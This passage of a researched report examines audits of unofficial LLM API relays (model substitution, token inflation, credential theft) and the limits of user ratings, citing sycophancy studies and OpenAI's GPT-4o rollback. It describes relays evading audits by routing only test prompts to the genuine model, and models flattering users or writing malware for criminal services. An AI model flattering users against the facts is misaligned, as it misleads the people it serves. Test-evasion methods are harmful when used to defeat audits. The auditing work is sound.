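Another method compares how often the genuine model and a relay's model give each answer. When asked for a random number, models give some numbers more often than others. Suppose the genuine model answers seven in 700 of 1,000 tries, while the relay's model does so in 20 of 50. Chance alone would produce such a large gap less than once in 100,000 audits. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) send five simple prompts of this kind 50 times each. They combine the five results so that one large mismatch still counts when the other four look normal. For the four models they priced, an audit cost less than five US cents. An older method, model equality testing, makes the same kind of comparison with longer texts.

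A rank-based test needs a copy of the genuine model. The tester sends a prompt to the relay, has the copy write 99 answers to the same prompt, and sorts all 100 answers by how likely the copy was to write each one. If the relay uses the same model, its answer could land anywhere in the order. If its answers keep landing near one end, the relay is probably using something else. The test suits models that anyone can download, but not Claude or GPT, because outsiders can't run copies of them.

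Many models can also use tools, such as web search. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model chooses each tool, because instructions added by a provider change these choices less than they change the model's wording.

Finally, a tester can check the bill. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The tester sends the same request to the relay and the official service, compares the token counts they report, and checks how much the relay deducted from the tester's account.

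Nearly all these methods require access to the genuine model, and many customers turned to relays because they couldn't get it. A rating site in another country can buy that access once and share the results with everyone.

### How often are the tests wrong?

Testers measure their accuracy by setting up services whose true model they know. Zhang and colleagues did this for two methods, one of which was LLMmap, a set of fingerprint questions.

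| Method | Substitutions caught | Genuine services wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 95% | 3% |
| Model equality testing, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 81% | 5% |
| *KBF* | 155 of 155 | 0 of 16 |
| *AgentProv* | 630 of 630 | 7%, when the provider adds instructions |
| BazaarLink's combined checks | 17 of 18 | 0 of 6 |

The perfect scores come from small samples, so they don't rule out a high rate of false flags. A test that wrongly flagged 17% of genuine services would still have a 5% chance of clearing 16 in a row, and one that wrongly flagged 39% would have the same chance of clearing BazaarLink's six.

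Instructions added by a provider often cause false alarms. *AgentProv* found that when a provider served the right model but added its own prompt, model equality testing wrongly flagged it 67% of the time and a rank-based test did so 53% of the time. Miao and colleagues also found that changed settings could make a genuine model fail. Customers in these cases aren't getting exactly what they ordered, but adding an instruction is a much smaller offence than charging for one model and supplying another.

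Partial substitution causes the opposite error, where the test misses a real swap. Wu and colleagues simulated it by mixing answers from different models. If a relay sent 10% of its Opus requests to the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, their test would detect it 94% of the time. But if it sent 25% of its GPT-6 Astra requests to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same company, the test would detect it only 4% of the time. Even if it sent half of them to Luna, the test would miss more than a fifth of cases. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers had chosen their questions using the same cheap models.

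Compressed models are even harder to detect. A seller can save money by storing a model's numbers less precisely, which changes its answers only slightly. Cai and colleagues trained software to distinguish such copies from the originals, but it did no better than chance. Model equality testing could sometimes detect a compressed version of a large model, but not when that version supplied only a fifth of the answers.

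A dishonest relay can also pass a test by recognising the test requests and sending only those to the genuine model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model learned to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. A failed test is therefore much easier to interpret than a pass, though a failure doesn't prove substitution.

### Eleven mismatches at three relays

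The most widely quoted audit is by Zhang and colleagues, who tested eight models at each of three relays between September and December 2025. They chose the relays from their list of 17 for popularity, accessibility and range of models. Of the 24 endpoints tested (each one model at one relay), 11, or 45.83%, matched the wrong model. Five were at one relay, four at another and two at the third.

People have applied this number more widely than the audit supports. In August 2026 a promotional article on China.com, *2026年AI中转站平台深度盘点* (2026), quoted it as the share of relay endpoints that fail verification and called substitution common across an industry of more than 2,000 Chinese relays. The audit covered only three of the 17 sellers on the researchers' own list, so its result can't be generalized even to the rest of that list, let alone to the industry.

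Some of the mismatches look like cost-cutting. One relay charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Two relays sold DeepSeek's reasoning model but apparently supplied the non-reasoning version.

Other matches are harder to explain as greed. At one relay GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, and at another GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. A cheating relay would have no obvious reason to supply these larger, more expensive models. At two relays, GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small free model, yet GPT-5's score on a mathematics competition fell by only two to eight percentage points. A model that small should have done far worse. The test may have detected a real difference in these cases but misidentified the substitute.

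The worst result came from a model that passed the fingerprint test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on US medical licensing exam questions through Google's official service but averaged 36.95% through the three relays. Its scores on a legal reasoning test were 40 to 43 points lower at the relays. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have supplied the right model with its "thinking" switched off or cut short to save money. The relays' medical scores were within a point of one another, so they may also have shared a supplier or a faulty setting. A rating site that checked only the model's identity would have passed all three, and a customer asking about a drug dose could have been badly misled.

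Zhang and colleagues found no detectable relationship between what a relay charged and how much accuracy it lost across the 24 endpoints (p = 0.49). But with only three sellers, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### Three other audits

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They trained software to recognise each model from features such as the length and structure of its reasoning. The software recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5. Nine of the gateways sold GPT-5. The software recognised at least 89% of the answers from five of them, but less than half from three others, with a low of 13%.

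Lin and colleagues also checked each gateway's charges for GPT-4o against its published prices. Eight charged the right amount, one charged 7.6% too much, and another 62.8% too much. A ranking based only on model identity would have recommended the gateway with the largest overcharge, because at least 90% of its answers were recognised for each of three models in the identity test.

BazaarLink covered far more sellers. Over two weeks in April 2026, it ran 625 tests on the 171 endpoints mentioned earlier. Ten showed a sign of substitution at least once, but only two of the 149 with enough data (1.3%) did so repeatedly.

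In the newest audit, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays in October 2026. Nine gave answers different enough from the official service's for the test to flag at least one model. Seven of the nine were among the ten cheap relays, and two were among the ten that charged the official price or more. Low prices may be a warning sign, but the evidence is weak because a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and because the researchers added more relays after an early look at four cheap ones.

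Unlike the other academic teams, Wu and colleagues repeated the whole test, 11 to 18 days after the first. Of 35 relay-and-model pairs, nine failed both times, five failed only the first time, and two failed only the second. Some of these changes were probably noise near the threshold. One relay failed the second round because it refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left refusals out.

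Their billing results show that a relay can charge its advertised price and still cost more than expected. Six relays let customers look up their balance automatically, and all six deducted exactly what their reported token counts implied. But one reported 4,418 input tokens for a question that OpenAI counted as 36. Even with a discount on most of the extra tokens, the input for 1,000 such questions would cost about 92 cents at that relay's prices instead of 5 cents. The relay may have inflated the count or added a long instruction to every request, and the customer pays the same in both cases. If it added an instruction, it was probably paying for those tokens too.

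### Why did one audit find 46% and another 1%?

| Audit | What it tested | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 models at each of 3 relays | 11 of 24 endpoints matched the wrong model |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 gateways | 3 of 9 mostly failed to answer like GPT-5 |
| Wu and colleagues | 2 models at 20 relays | 9 relays flagged at first, 6 of them again later |
| BazaarLink | 171 resellers' endpoints | 10 with a sign of substitution, 2 of 149 repeatedly |

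Much of the gap probably comes from sampling. The relays that academics used in 2024 may be very different from the ones BazaarLink found in 2026. Wu and colleagues accepted only services with an English interface that took credit cards or PayPal, which would exclude many of the relays that serve mainland China. The results also depend on whether a study counts endpoints or sellers. Zhang and colleagues found mismatches at 46% of endpoints, but all three of their relays had at least two, so a count of sellers could have given 100%.

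The audits also set different thresholds. Zhang and colleagues counted any endpoint whose answers most resembled the wrong model's. BazaarLink required several kinds of evidence to agree, and its 1.3% figure included only endpoints where the signs of substitution recurred. It averaged fewer than four tests per endpoint, so a relay that substituted models only occasionally could easily have gone undetected. But strictness alone is unlikely to explain a 35-fold difference. When Wu and colleagues counted only relays that failed twice, the number fell only from nine to six.

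Self-interest may also have affected the figures, since a low one makes BazaarLink's own trade look respectable and a shocking one brings academics more attention. These motives don't prove that anyone distorted the data, and the differences in sampling are large enough to matter even if no one did.

### What does a failed test prove?

Before accusing a provider of cheating, a rating site needs to know how likely the accusation is to be right, which depends on how common cheating is as well as on the test's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of cheating ones. The table applies these error rates to 1,000 endpoints, using the highest and lowest rates of cheating found in the audits.

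| | If 45.8% cheat | If 1.3% cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating endpoints that fail | 435 of 458 | 12 of 13 |
| Honest endpoints that fail | 16 of 542 | 30 of 987 |
| Chance that a failed endpoint is cheating | 96% | 29% |

A failed test is nearly conclusive evidence of cheating in the market where cheating is common, but probably a false alarm in the market where it is rare. In the second market, a site that blacklisted relays after one failed test would mostly blacklist honest ones.

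A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. An endpoint that failed both would be about 93% likely to be cheating, even in the market where only 1.3% cheat. But the errors often won't be independent. If a relay adds a harmless instruction to every request, it may fail the same test every time. A better second test would measure something different, such as tool choices if the first measured wording. BazaarLink's rule that different kinds of evidence must agree is sensible for this reason, although six genuine services are too few to show how well the rule works.

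### Theft, tampering and closure

Some relays do worse than supply a cheap model. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) examined 28 paid and 400 free routers, which is another name for these middlemen. Nine tampered with what passed through them, 17 used login credentials that the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted account. These are small shares, but one such router could harm a customer far more than a year of slightly worse answers.

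Two of the routers misbehaved only after certain conditions were met, so a rating site that tests briefly could give such a router a clean record. Wu and colleagues found no tampering in 3,332 responses, but they used harmless, one-off requests, which they note might not trigger hidden misconduct.

Closure is harder still to predict from test results. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified, two closed during the team's measurements and two more had closed by April 2026. If all 17 were open the previous September, they closed at roughly 0.9% a week. That is well below the 3.2% at which the prepaid provider in the earlier example would run off with its customers' money. But this average is a poor guide to the risk in a week when a supplier cuts off a relay or the police start looking into it. Lesser-known relays may also close more often.

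Zhang and colleagues describe research projects stranded by the closures, but don't say what happened to customers' prepaid credit. Refunds matter for judging the operators, because a relay that shuts down and refunds everyone has gone out of business without cheating its customers.

TokenAPI Scan tries to give early warning by tracking how often a relay is down, whether its answers are slowing, and whether its operator is anonymous. Downtime and slowing answers might reveal a business in decline, but an operator who plans to take the money has an incentive to keep the service running smoothly until the last day. Anonymity does little to distinguish one relay from another because nearly all operators are anonymous.

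### How the ranking sites score relays

TokenAPI Scan ranks a relay on its main leaderboard after three tests and labels its confidence in each score high, medium or low, depending on the number of tests. A relay that substituted models on a quarter of days would still have a 42% chance of passing all three tests if they were run on randomly chosen days.

The site also uses Bayesian smoothing, which pulls a relay's score towards the average until enough results have come in. The site keeps its exact weights secret, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the average score is 80 and every relay starts with ten imaginary tests at that score. A newcomer with three perfect scores of 100 would then be rated 85, while a relay that averaged 95 over 200 tests would get 94. This treats newcomers fairly and keeps a few lucky results from misleading buyers.

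But smoothed ratings are slow to reflect a change in a relay's quality. If the relay with 200 tests switched to a cheap model and scored 40 on its next ten tests, its rating would fall only from 94 to 92, and it would still rank above the newcomer. The formula therefore has the same problem that Cripps and colleagues found with long good records.

Another site, apiranking, reportedly deals with this by counting only the last 30 days. According to *2026年AI中转站平台深度盘点*, the site tests 86 relays every six hours, sends the tests from more than 30 locations to make them harder to recognise, and grades a relay after five rounds. Five rounds take little more than a day, so they are a weak check on a relay that behaves differently from week to week. The 30-day window also makes grades slow to reflect changes. If the grade were a simple average, a relay whose score dropped from 95 to 40 would still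 average 82 a week later.

The article promotes apiranking, so its claims need some caution. According to the article, the academic audit cited and verified the site, but Zhang and colleagues give hvoy.ai and cctest.ai as their examples when they discuss testing sites.

Several rankings measure much less than their names suggest. AI API Relay Guide's *AI API Relay Ranking* gave services total scores, with OpenRouter first at 85, before measuring speed or reliability or verifying any models. LMSpeed combines user-submitted tests with its own periodic checks and calls its rankings "advisory only". Some of its speed figures are based on five tests. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* has a much firmer basis, because the company runs its own copy of a model and reports each provider's accuracy as a percentage of that copy's. But this is practical only for models that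 outsiders can run.

To interpret these sites' scores, readers need to know how often the sites are wrong. Wu and colleagues found neither validation data nor false-alarm rates in the public descriptions of two relay-ranking sites, Hvoy AI and LLMTest. By that standard, BazaarLink's six genuine services count in its favour, though six is a small number.

Rating sites will inevitably make mistakes, so relays need a way to contest their ratings. TokenAPI Scan takes complaints in a public forum, keeps the evidence behind each test for at least 90 days, and promises to correct and re-score any test that relied on a faulty check. According to its *llm-api.net relay probe report*, BazaarLink lets an operator ask for a correction and, after checking, will mark the result as clarified or remove it. Both sites judge complaints against themselves, but that is still better than nothing, and TokenAPI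 Scan's public forum lets readers see what the relay said.

BazaarLink also lets customers run 84 standard checks on any relay, using their own account. The results show how the relay is behaving that day, which avoids the problem of stale rankings. Customers must send BazaarLink a password-like key to the account, and the company recommends using one with a low spending limit and cancelling it afterwards.

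The "model verification passed" badges on some relays' price lists have none of these safeguards. One relay that Wu and colleagues tested charged the official price for GPT-6 Astra and matched OpenAI's accuracy in early October. On 20 October its score was 25 percentage points below OpenAI's, and some of its answers said the Super Bowl played in February 2026 hadn't happened yet. A badge awarded after the first test would have been out of date in under three weeks. A badge would need to link to a tester's own page showing the date, model and latest result to be of much use, so that the relay couldn't keep displaying a pass it had since lost.

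### Have the rankings changed anything?

None of these audits or ranking sites measures whether customers leave a relay after a bad result, or whether the relay then behaves better. The badges suggest that some sellers think buyers care about verification, but a seller can display a badge without changing its service.

Better scores over time wouldn't prove that a ranking site had caused the improvement. Of the 14 relay-and-model pairs that failed Wu and colleagues' first round of tests and took part in the second, five passed the second. Wu and colleagues didn't name the relays, so nobody could have switched because of their findings. If a ranking site had published the first results, it could easily have claimed credit for all five.

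A fair test of whether publishing ratings has an effect would need a comparison group. A site could test 100 relays, publish the results for a random half, and hold back the rest for two months. If customers respond to ratings, relays whose bad results were published should lose more business than those with equally bad unpublished results. If operators respond, relays with published results should also do better in later tests than the others. The site would have to disguise those tests, because an operator who has just received a bad rating has a strong incentive to find out which customer is the tester. Holding back warnings would be hard to justify for a relay caught stealing, but less so for one with a borderline score.

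For now, the case that rankings discipline relays depends on evidence from other markets. Bad ratings reduced sales on eBay and the darknet, but those ratings appeared on the page where people bought things, whereas a relay's customer has to know that a ranking site exists and visit it.

### Could proof replace reputation?

A customer who could verify every answer wouldn't need to know whether a relay had been honest before. One way to verify answers is with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. TokenAPI Scan already does this in a limited way by checking the signature on Claude's reasoning. According to the site, a relay can't forge this signature without Anthropic's key, so a valid one shows that the request reached the real Claude. But it shows this only for that one test, and a relay could send tests to Claude and other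 requests elsewhere.

In a fuller scheme, the AI company would sign every answer together with the customer's request, the model's name and the settings. If a relay swapped one request in fifty, the customer could detect the swap on that request without statistics. The signature would need to cover the settings because the version of Gemini that scored 37% would have passed a check of the model's name alone. Wu and colleagues add that signing the answer doesn't verify the bill, and that a signed token count could still be wrong.

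Anthropic and OpenAI would have to provide the signatures, but they don't want people to use unofficial relays. Signatures would protect their models' reputations from bad imitations, but would also make the better relays easier to trust. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI companies take the smaller step of offering a simple service for checking a model's identity.

Secure hardware is the other route. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off parts of a computer chip. It works roughly like this:

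1. The seller loads the model and the program that runs it into the sealed area.
2. The chip computes a short code that identifies exactly what is inside and signs it with a key from the manufacturer.
3. The customer's software compares that code with the published code for the genuine model and refuses to send anything if they differ.

This is more practical than a purely mathematical proof that a model ran correctly, which takes far too much computing for large models. But it only works if sellers have suitable chips and choose to use them.

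The method works best for models that anyone can download, since the seller has the model and can load it. A relay for Claude or GPT doesn't have the model, so it can prove only what its own forwarding program does. In one design that Wu and colleagues describe, the customer checks that program before sending any readable text. This could still be valuable for privacy, because the check could show that the program keeps no copies, which no review could reveal. It wouldn't show what the relay's own supplier does with the text.

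Customers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever examined the program and declared it harmless. Signatures and sealed chips also don't protect a prepaid balance.

Adoption may be the largest obstacle. Ordinary relays like those Wu and colleagues tested don't support either kind of proof, and a relay that hides its suppliers has good reason not to start offering it. If enough honest sellers offered proof, buyers could treat its absence as a warning, but they can't yet because almost no relays offer it.

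## Which harms can customers' ratings not catch?

Signatures and sealed chips could show a customer which model answered, but not whether the answer helped the customer or how it affected other people. Customers' ratings are similarly limited because they reflect only what customers noticed and minded. A customer may never see a harm, may be among the majority who escape it, may enjoy it, or may be inflicting it on someone else.

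### Leaks with no return address

If a relay secretly sells its customers' prompts, its service doesn't get any slower or worse. The damage may come months later, perhaps as a fraudulent email that mentions a real contract. By then most customers have already posted their reviews. A customer who pasted the contract into four AI services and emailed it to two colleagues also can't easily tell which of the six leaked it.

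A tester can plant bait, such as the login credentials that Liu and colleagues used, but this exposes only a thief who uses it. A relay that sells prompts in bulk as training data might never try a planted password.

Testers can also look at how a seller handles accounts. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, studied 20 undressing sites in July 2024. They opened accounts on 17 of them and found a way to delete the account on only one. Two of the 20 sites charged extra to delete a user's history. A rating site could mark sellers down for this, but a delete button wouldn't prove much, because a customer can't check whether the seller erased anything.

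### What 300 clean reviews prove

Suppose a companion app gives dangerous advice to a small share of its customers, p. If each customer's experience is independent of the others', the chance that n reviews contain no incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out a value of p only if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is therefore the one for which:

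(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three". With 300 clean reviews, the true rate could still be about 1%, so an app with 100,000 customers could be harming 1,000 of them. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a rating site would need 30,000 clean reviews.

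Reviews are also poor at showing which of two apps is more dangerous. Suppose one app harms 1 customer in 1,000 and another harms 1 in 10,000. The first has a 74% chance of getting 300 reviews with no reports of harm, and the second has a 97% chance. Most shoppers would therefore see no reports of harm for either app, though the first is ten times as dangerous. A single report would reveal little about an app's rate of harm, because one incident in 300 reviews is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54.

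These figures assume that every harmed customer says so in a review. If only one in ten does, 300 reviews that report no harm are compatible with a harm rate of about 10%. Some victims are too ashamed to write a review, and others have died. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, mentions lawsuits over two teenagers who died by suicide after prolonged use of AI companions.

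Testers can provoke rare events instead of waiting for them. Suppose an app responds dangerously to one in 100,000 ordinary messages, but to one in five messages from someone in a crisis. Ten test conversations with a tester posing as someone in a crisis would have an 89% chance of exposing the problem. This works only if the tester thinks of the right situation to try.

### Answers that people like too much

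Customers' ratings can miss harms that customers enjoy, such as sycophancy, which in an AI model means agreeing with users or flattering them more than the facts justify. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the flattering model then rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to make amends. Yet they thought its answers were better, trusted it more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. A site that ranked the two models by user reviews would have put the flattering one first.

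The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other model, though, because people may have marked it down for condemning their behaviour. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one in a three-week study of 1,364 people. Those who discussed their problems with the flattering AI found the conversations more helpful, but they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social contacts (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate test, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best.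 The loss of social satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but customers' ratings of the AI would not have shown it.

Users can also rate a model lower for being more accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, this version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for one told to agree with the user. In a separate study, people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week and rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the ordinary one.

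Those people hadn't seen the accuracy test, so the result doesn't show that they preferred wrong answers. They may have disliked the model's tone. In any case, a company that cared only about its ratings would have kept the less accurate version.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides good evidence on the other side. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing and giving money away. Their AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Even so, people with opposite first inclinations ended up closer together when they talked to the AI than when they had no AI, and they did slightly better on questions with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the AI to push people further apart. Users found the AI less useful and less enjoyable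 when it flattered them more heavily.

User ratings may therefore restrain a model that flatters too crudely, but they seem much less able to distinguish an ordinary, mildly flattering model from a more candid one. Tasks also differ in how easily users can separate facts from flattery. Someone choosing an investment can learn from a biased adviser's facts and discount the praise, but someone who asks whether they were right to shout at their sister mostly gets a judgment.

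A rating site might catch more flattery if it asked users whether a model ever disagreed with them instead of asking for stars. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people asked directly about flattery rated the more sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher for sycophancy. Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the quarrel study, told Stanford University (2026) that users know that models flatter. But participants in that study often called the flattering model "objective". In *Invisible Saboteurs*, a small experiment by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), most of the novices who worked on a technical problem with a sycophantic chatbot didn't notice its sycophancy, and some blamed their own prompts. People may recognise flattery in general more easily than in an answer about themselves.

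### How thumbs-up votes helped to spoil a model

An AI company can use ratings to train a model as well as to judge it, and then customers' taste for flattery becomes part of the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a candid account of an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT:

1. In training, OpenAI scores a model's responses on several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.
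2. Before the launch, the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy.
3. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the users' approval and launched anyway, finishing on 25 April 2025.
4. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

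OpenAI thinks that the votes and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, but it can't say exactly how much the votes mattered. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The experts, not the customers, were right, at least about how the model would behave with everyone else.

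Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, because it keeps people coming back. OpenAI's quick retreat is some evidence against that, since a company can apparently lose by flattering its users too much. But OpenAI had named staff, internal testers and a public reputation. The anonymous operator of a companion app might see no reason to stop the flattery if it was profitable.

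Drugs and gambling are older examples of the same problem. An addicted buyer may sincerely give a heroin vendor five stars every week. A gambler who has lost the rent money can honestly praise a casino for paying out small wins on time. In Klein and Leffler's theory, the prospect of repeat business keeps a seller honest, but if the product is addictive, repeat business may be a symptom of the harm.

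### When the customer is doing the damage

Customers' reviews of undressing sites don't reflect the harm to the women in the pictures, and neither do the sites' prices. Of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied, 19 specialised in pictures of women. Half of the 20 mentioned that users needed the consent of the person pictured, but none verified it. At the cheapest paid rate, an image cost 31 cents on average.

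Often the harm is the reason for the purchase. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied requests for such images and discussions about them, and found that power and control were more basic motives than sexual gratification. Some users posted the pictures publicly to humiliate the victim as much as possible. A customer with that aim might well give five stars for realism, and the score would then measure how much damage the service can do.

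The pictures that nudification sites make injure the people they show and also work as reviews of the sites. In *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (2025), Gibson, Butler and colleagues explain that people use the pictures to show off, and that sites take advantage of this to advertise themselves with branded watermarks and referral links.

Articles already rank the "top" undressing apps, often discussing their features, and Gibson and colleagues found their sample partly through these articles. Eight of the 20 sites ran affiliate programmes, and the six that disclosed their terms paid affiliates between 25% and 50% of the revenue from each new customer. Even a rating site that listed the most harmful services to warn the public would also help customers find them. Gibson and colleagues left out all the names because they feared sending the sites more visitors.

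Underground services that sell AI for crime show how a working reputation system can make things worse. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for listings up to October 2023. They found 14 services that offered to write things like malicious software and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. One service took in more than $28,000 in two months. Some of the tools produced working malicious code that antivirus scanners missed.

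Others were frauds. The researchers paid for three services and never received access, and buyers on the forums complained of similar treatment. Two sellers gave the researchers free copies, which let a buyer test the product before paying.

Complaints and free trials should drive dishonest sellers off the forum, which increases the harm its members can do. A seller who takes a criminal's money and delivers nothing hurts only the criminal, while a reliable seller equips that criminal to defraud hundreds of people.

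A trusted name can also outlast the service behind it. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks reported that newer services were using the best-known name from 2023, although they ran on different models, including xAI's Grok. Buyers evidently still recognised the brand and trusted it to help them attack people.

### Can experts and public shaming fill the gap?

Experts can rate products without being customers. They can read a privacy policy, test a product with a simulated crisis, or refuse to recommend it because it harms other people. A proposal published in ProMarket calls for voluntary AI ratings modelled on the American film industry's, with labels such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". Developers would submit their products to independent evaluators, and a council of companies, regulators, academics and consumer groups would oversee the system. State attorneys general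 would pursue anyone who faked a rating.

This could help parents choose among reputable products. But the most dangerous sellers wouldn't apply, just as the worst casinos had little reason to seek eCOGRA's seal. Film ratings also work partly because cinemas enforce them, while an app that reaches users through its own website has no intermediary to enforce a rating.

App stores are the nearest equivalent, and their record isn't encouraging. *Dangerous by Design*, an investigation by the American watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, found that undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores had been downloaded 483 million times in total. Thirty-one of the apps were rated suitable for minors. The stores base such age ratings largely on developers' answers to a questionnaire, so these ratings were closer to a seller's claim than to an expert's judgement.

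Independent experts are better than customers at finding problems. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for parents, tests AI products with accounts set up as if for teenagers. In April 2025 it rated the companion apps Character.AI, Nomi and Replika an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Six months later Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters. The rating may have contributed, but the timing alone can't show this, because families had also sued the company, and the company cited news reports and questions from regulators when it explained the change.

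The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has outside experts grade AI companies on safety. In July 2025 its AI Safety Index gave none of seven companies more than a C+ overall, or more than a D for their plans to keep very powerful AI under control. The best overall grade that December was still a C+. This is only weak evidence that the index had little effect on the companies, because five months is a short time and a company might improve without moving up a grade. The index also relies heavily on published policies and companies' survey answers, so its graders would have almost nothing to go on when assessing an anonymous relay.

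Experts can still put pressure on the better-known companies that an obscure seller depends on. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps these companies for AI-generated intimate images, including search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and payment processors. Gibson and colleagues recount a precedent from junk email, in which researchers traced a spam network's revenue to three banks and halted the network.

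Shaming has had some effect on undressing apps. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* notes that Apple removed individual apps after media investigations. Yet in January 2026 the group still found dozens in each of the two stores. In June 2025 Meta announced a crackdown on ads for these tools, but Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 such ads on Facebook and Instagram from 10 September that year. Ten leading undressing sites together received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The companies apparently act on the examples journalists send them but do much less to keep out new ones.

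Payment firms might be a more effective target. Four of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied gave discounts of 10% to 20% for paying in cryptocurrency, which suggests that many customers would otherwise pay some other way. Such sites would probably lose a good deal of business if they could no longer accept cards and PayPal. But five sites already accepted only cryptocurrency, so shaming card companies would not affect them.

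## Does reputation replace law or depend on it?

Card companies and app stores may drop a harmful seller to avoid bad publicity, but they also have laws to worry about, so it is hard to tell how much reputation matters on its own. Most of the evidence on ratings has the same problem, since even early eBay had binding contracts and fraud investigators behind its feedback scores. To learn what each kind of protection adds, economists have looked for cases where one changed and the other stayed roughly the same.

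### A guarantee that helped and one that backfired

In 2009 eBay began to give its best sellers a "Top Rated" badge, and the next year it extended its refund guarantee to most purchases that went wrong. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) found that once buyers had the guarantee, they paid a smaller premium for sellers with the badge. Sellers also improved their service, and bad sellers left the site faster. The paper estimates that the guarantee raised the total benefit from trade by 2.9%.

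The premium presumably fell because buyers who can get refunds have less need of a trustworthy seller. A smaller premium gives sellers less to lose by cheating, but the guarantee also removes much of what they would gain. Suppose a badge adds $1 to each sale, and a seller could gain $15 by keeping a buyer's money. The badge is worth protecting only if the seller expects at least 15 more sales. If a guarantee cuts the premium to 50 cents but lets eBay recover the money nine times out of ten, cheating gains the seller only $1.50 on average, so the prospect of three more sales is enough to keep the seller honest.

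An earlier guarantee in China seems to have done harm. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, studied Eachnet, a close copy of eBay that handled nearly 90% of China's online trade between individuals. In October 2001, Eachnet started refunding cheated buyers up to 3,000 yuan, enough to cover 98% of purchases in full. Eleven months later, it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and made buyers bear the first 100 yuan of any loss.

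The cut in protection affected cheap and expensive items differently, so the researchers could separate its effect from Eachnet's general growth. When protection was more generous, sellers received less positive feedback and more official warnings for misconduct. There were also fewer sellers and listings, and fewer listings ended in a sale.

Cai and colleagues explain this with a model in which some sellers are always honest and others are strategic, cheating when it pays. A strategic seller cheats if good quality would cost more than the expected penalty, which is the penalty times the chance that the buyer complains. A guarantee makes buyers willing to pay more, and the higher prices attract both kinds of seller, but especially the strategic ones. The guarantee raised the reward for entering the market without making cheats pay for the refunds.

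Refunds also give buyers a reason to complain, so some of the extra warnings may reflect more reporting rather than more cheating. But more reporting wouldn't easily explain why the market grew more slowly.

eBay could usually recover a refund from a seller who cheated. Eachnet's traders paid each other outside the site, and its warnings carried no fine, although a third one meant expulsion. A rating site that promised to refund customers of bad AI relays would be in a worse position than Eachnet, because Eachnet had at least checked its sellers' government identity cards.

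### Reviews against licences

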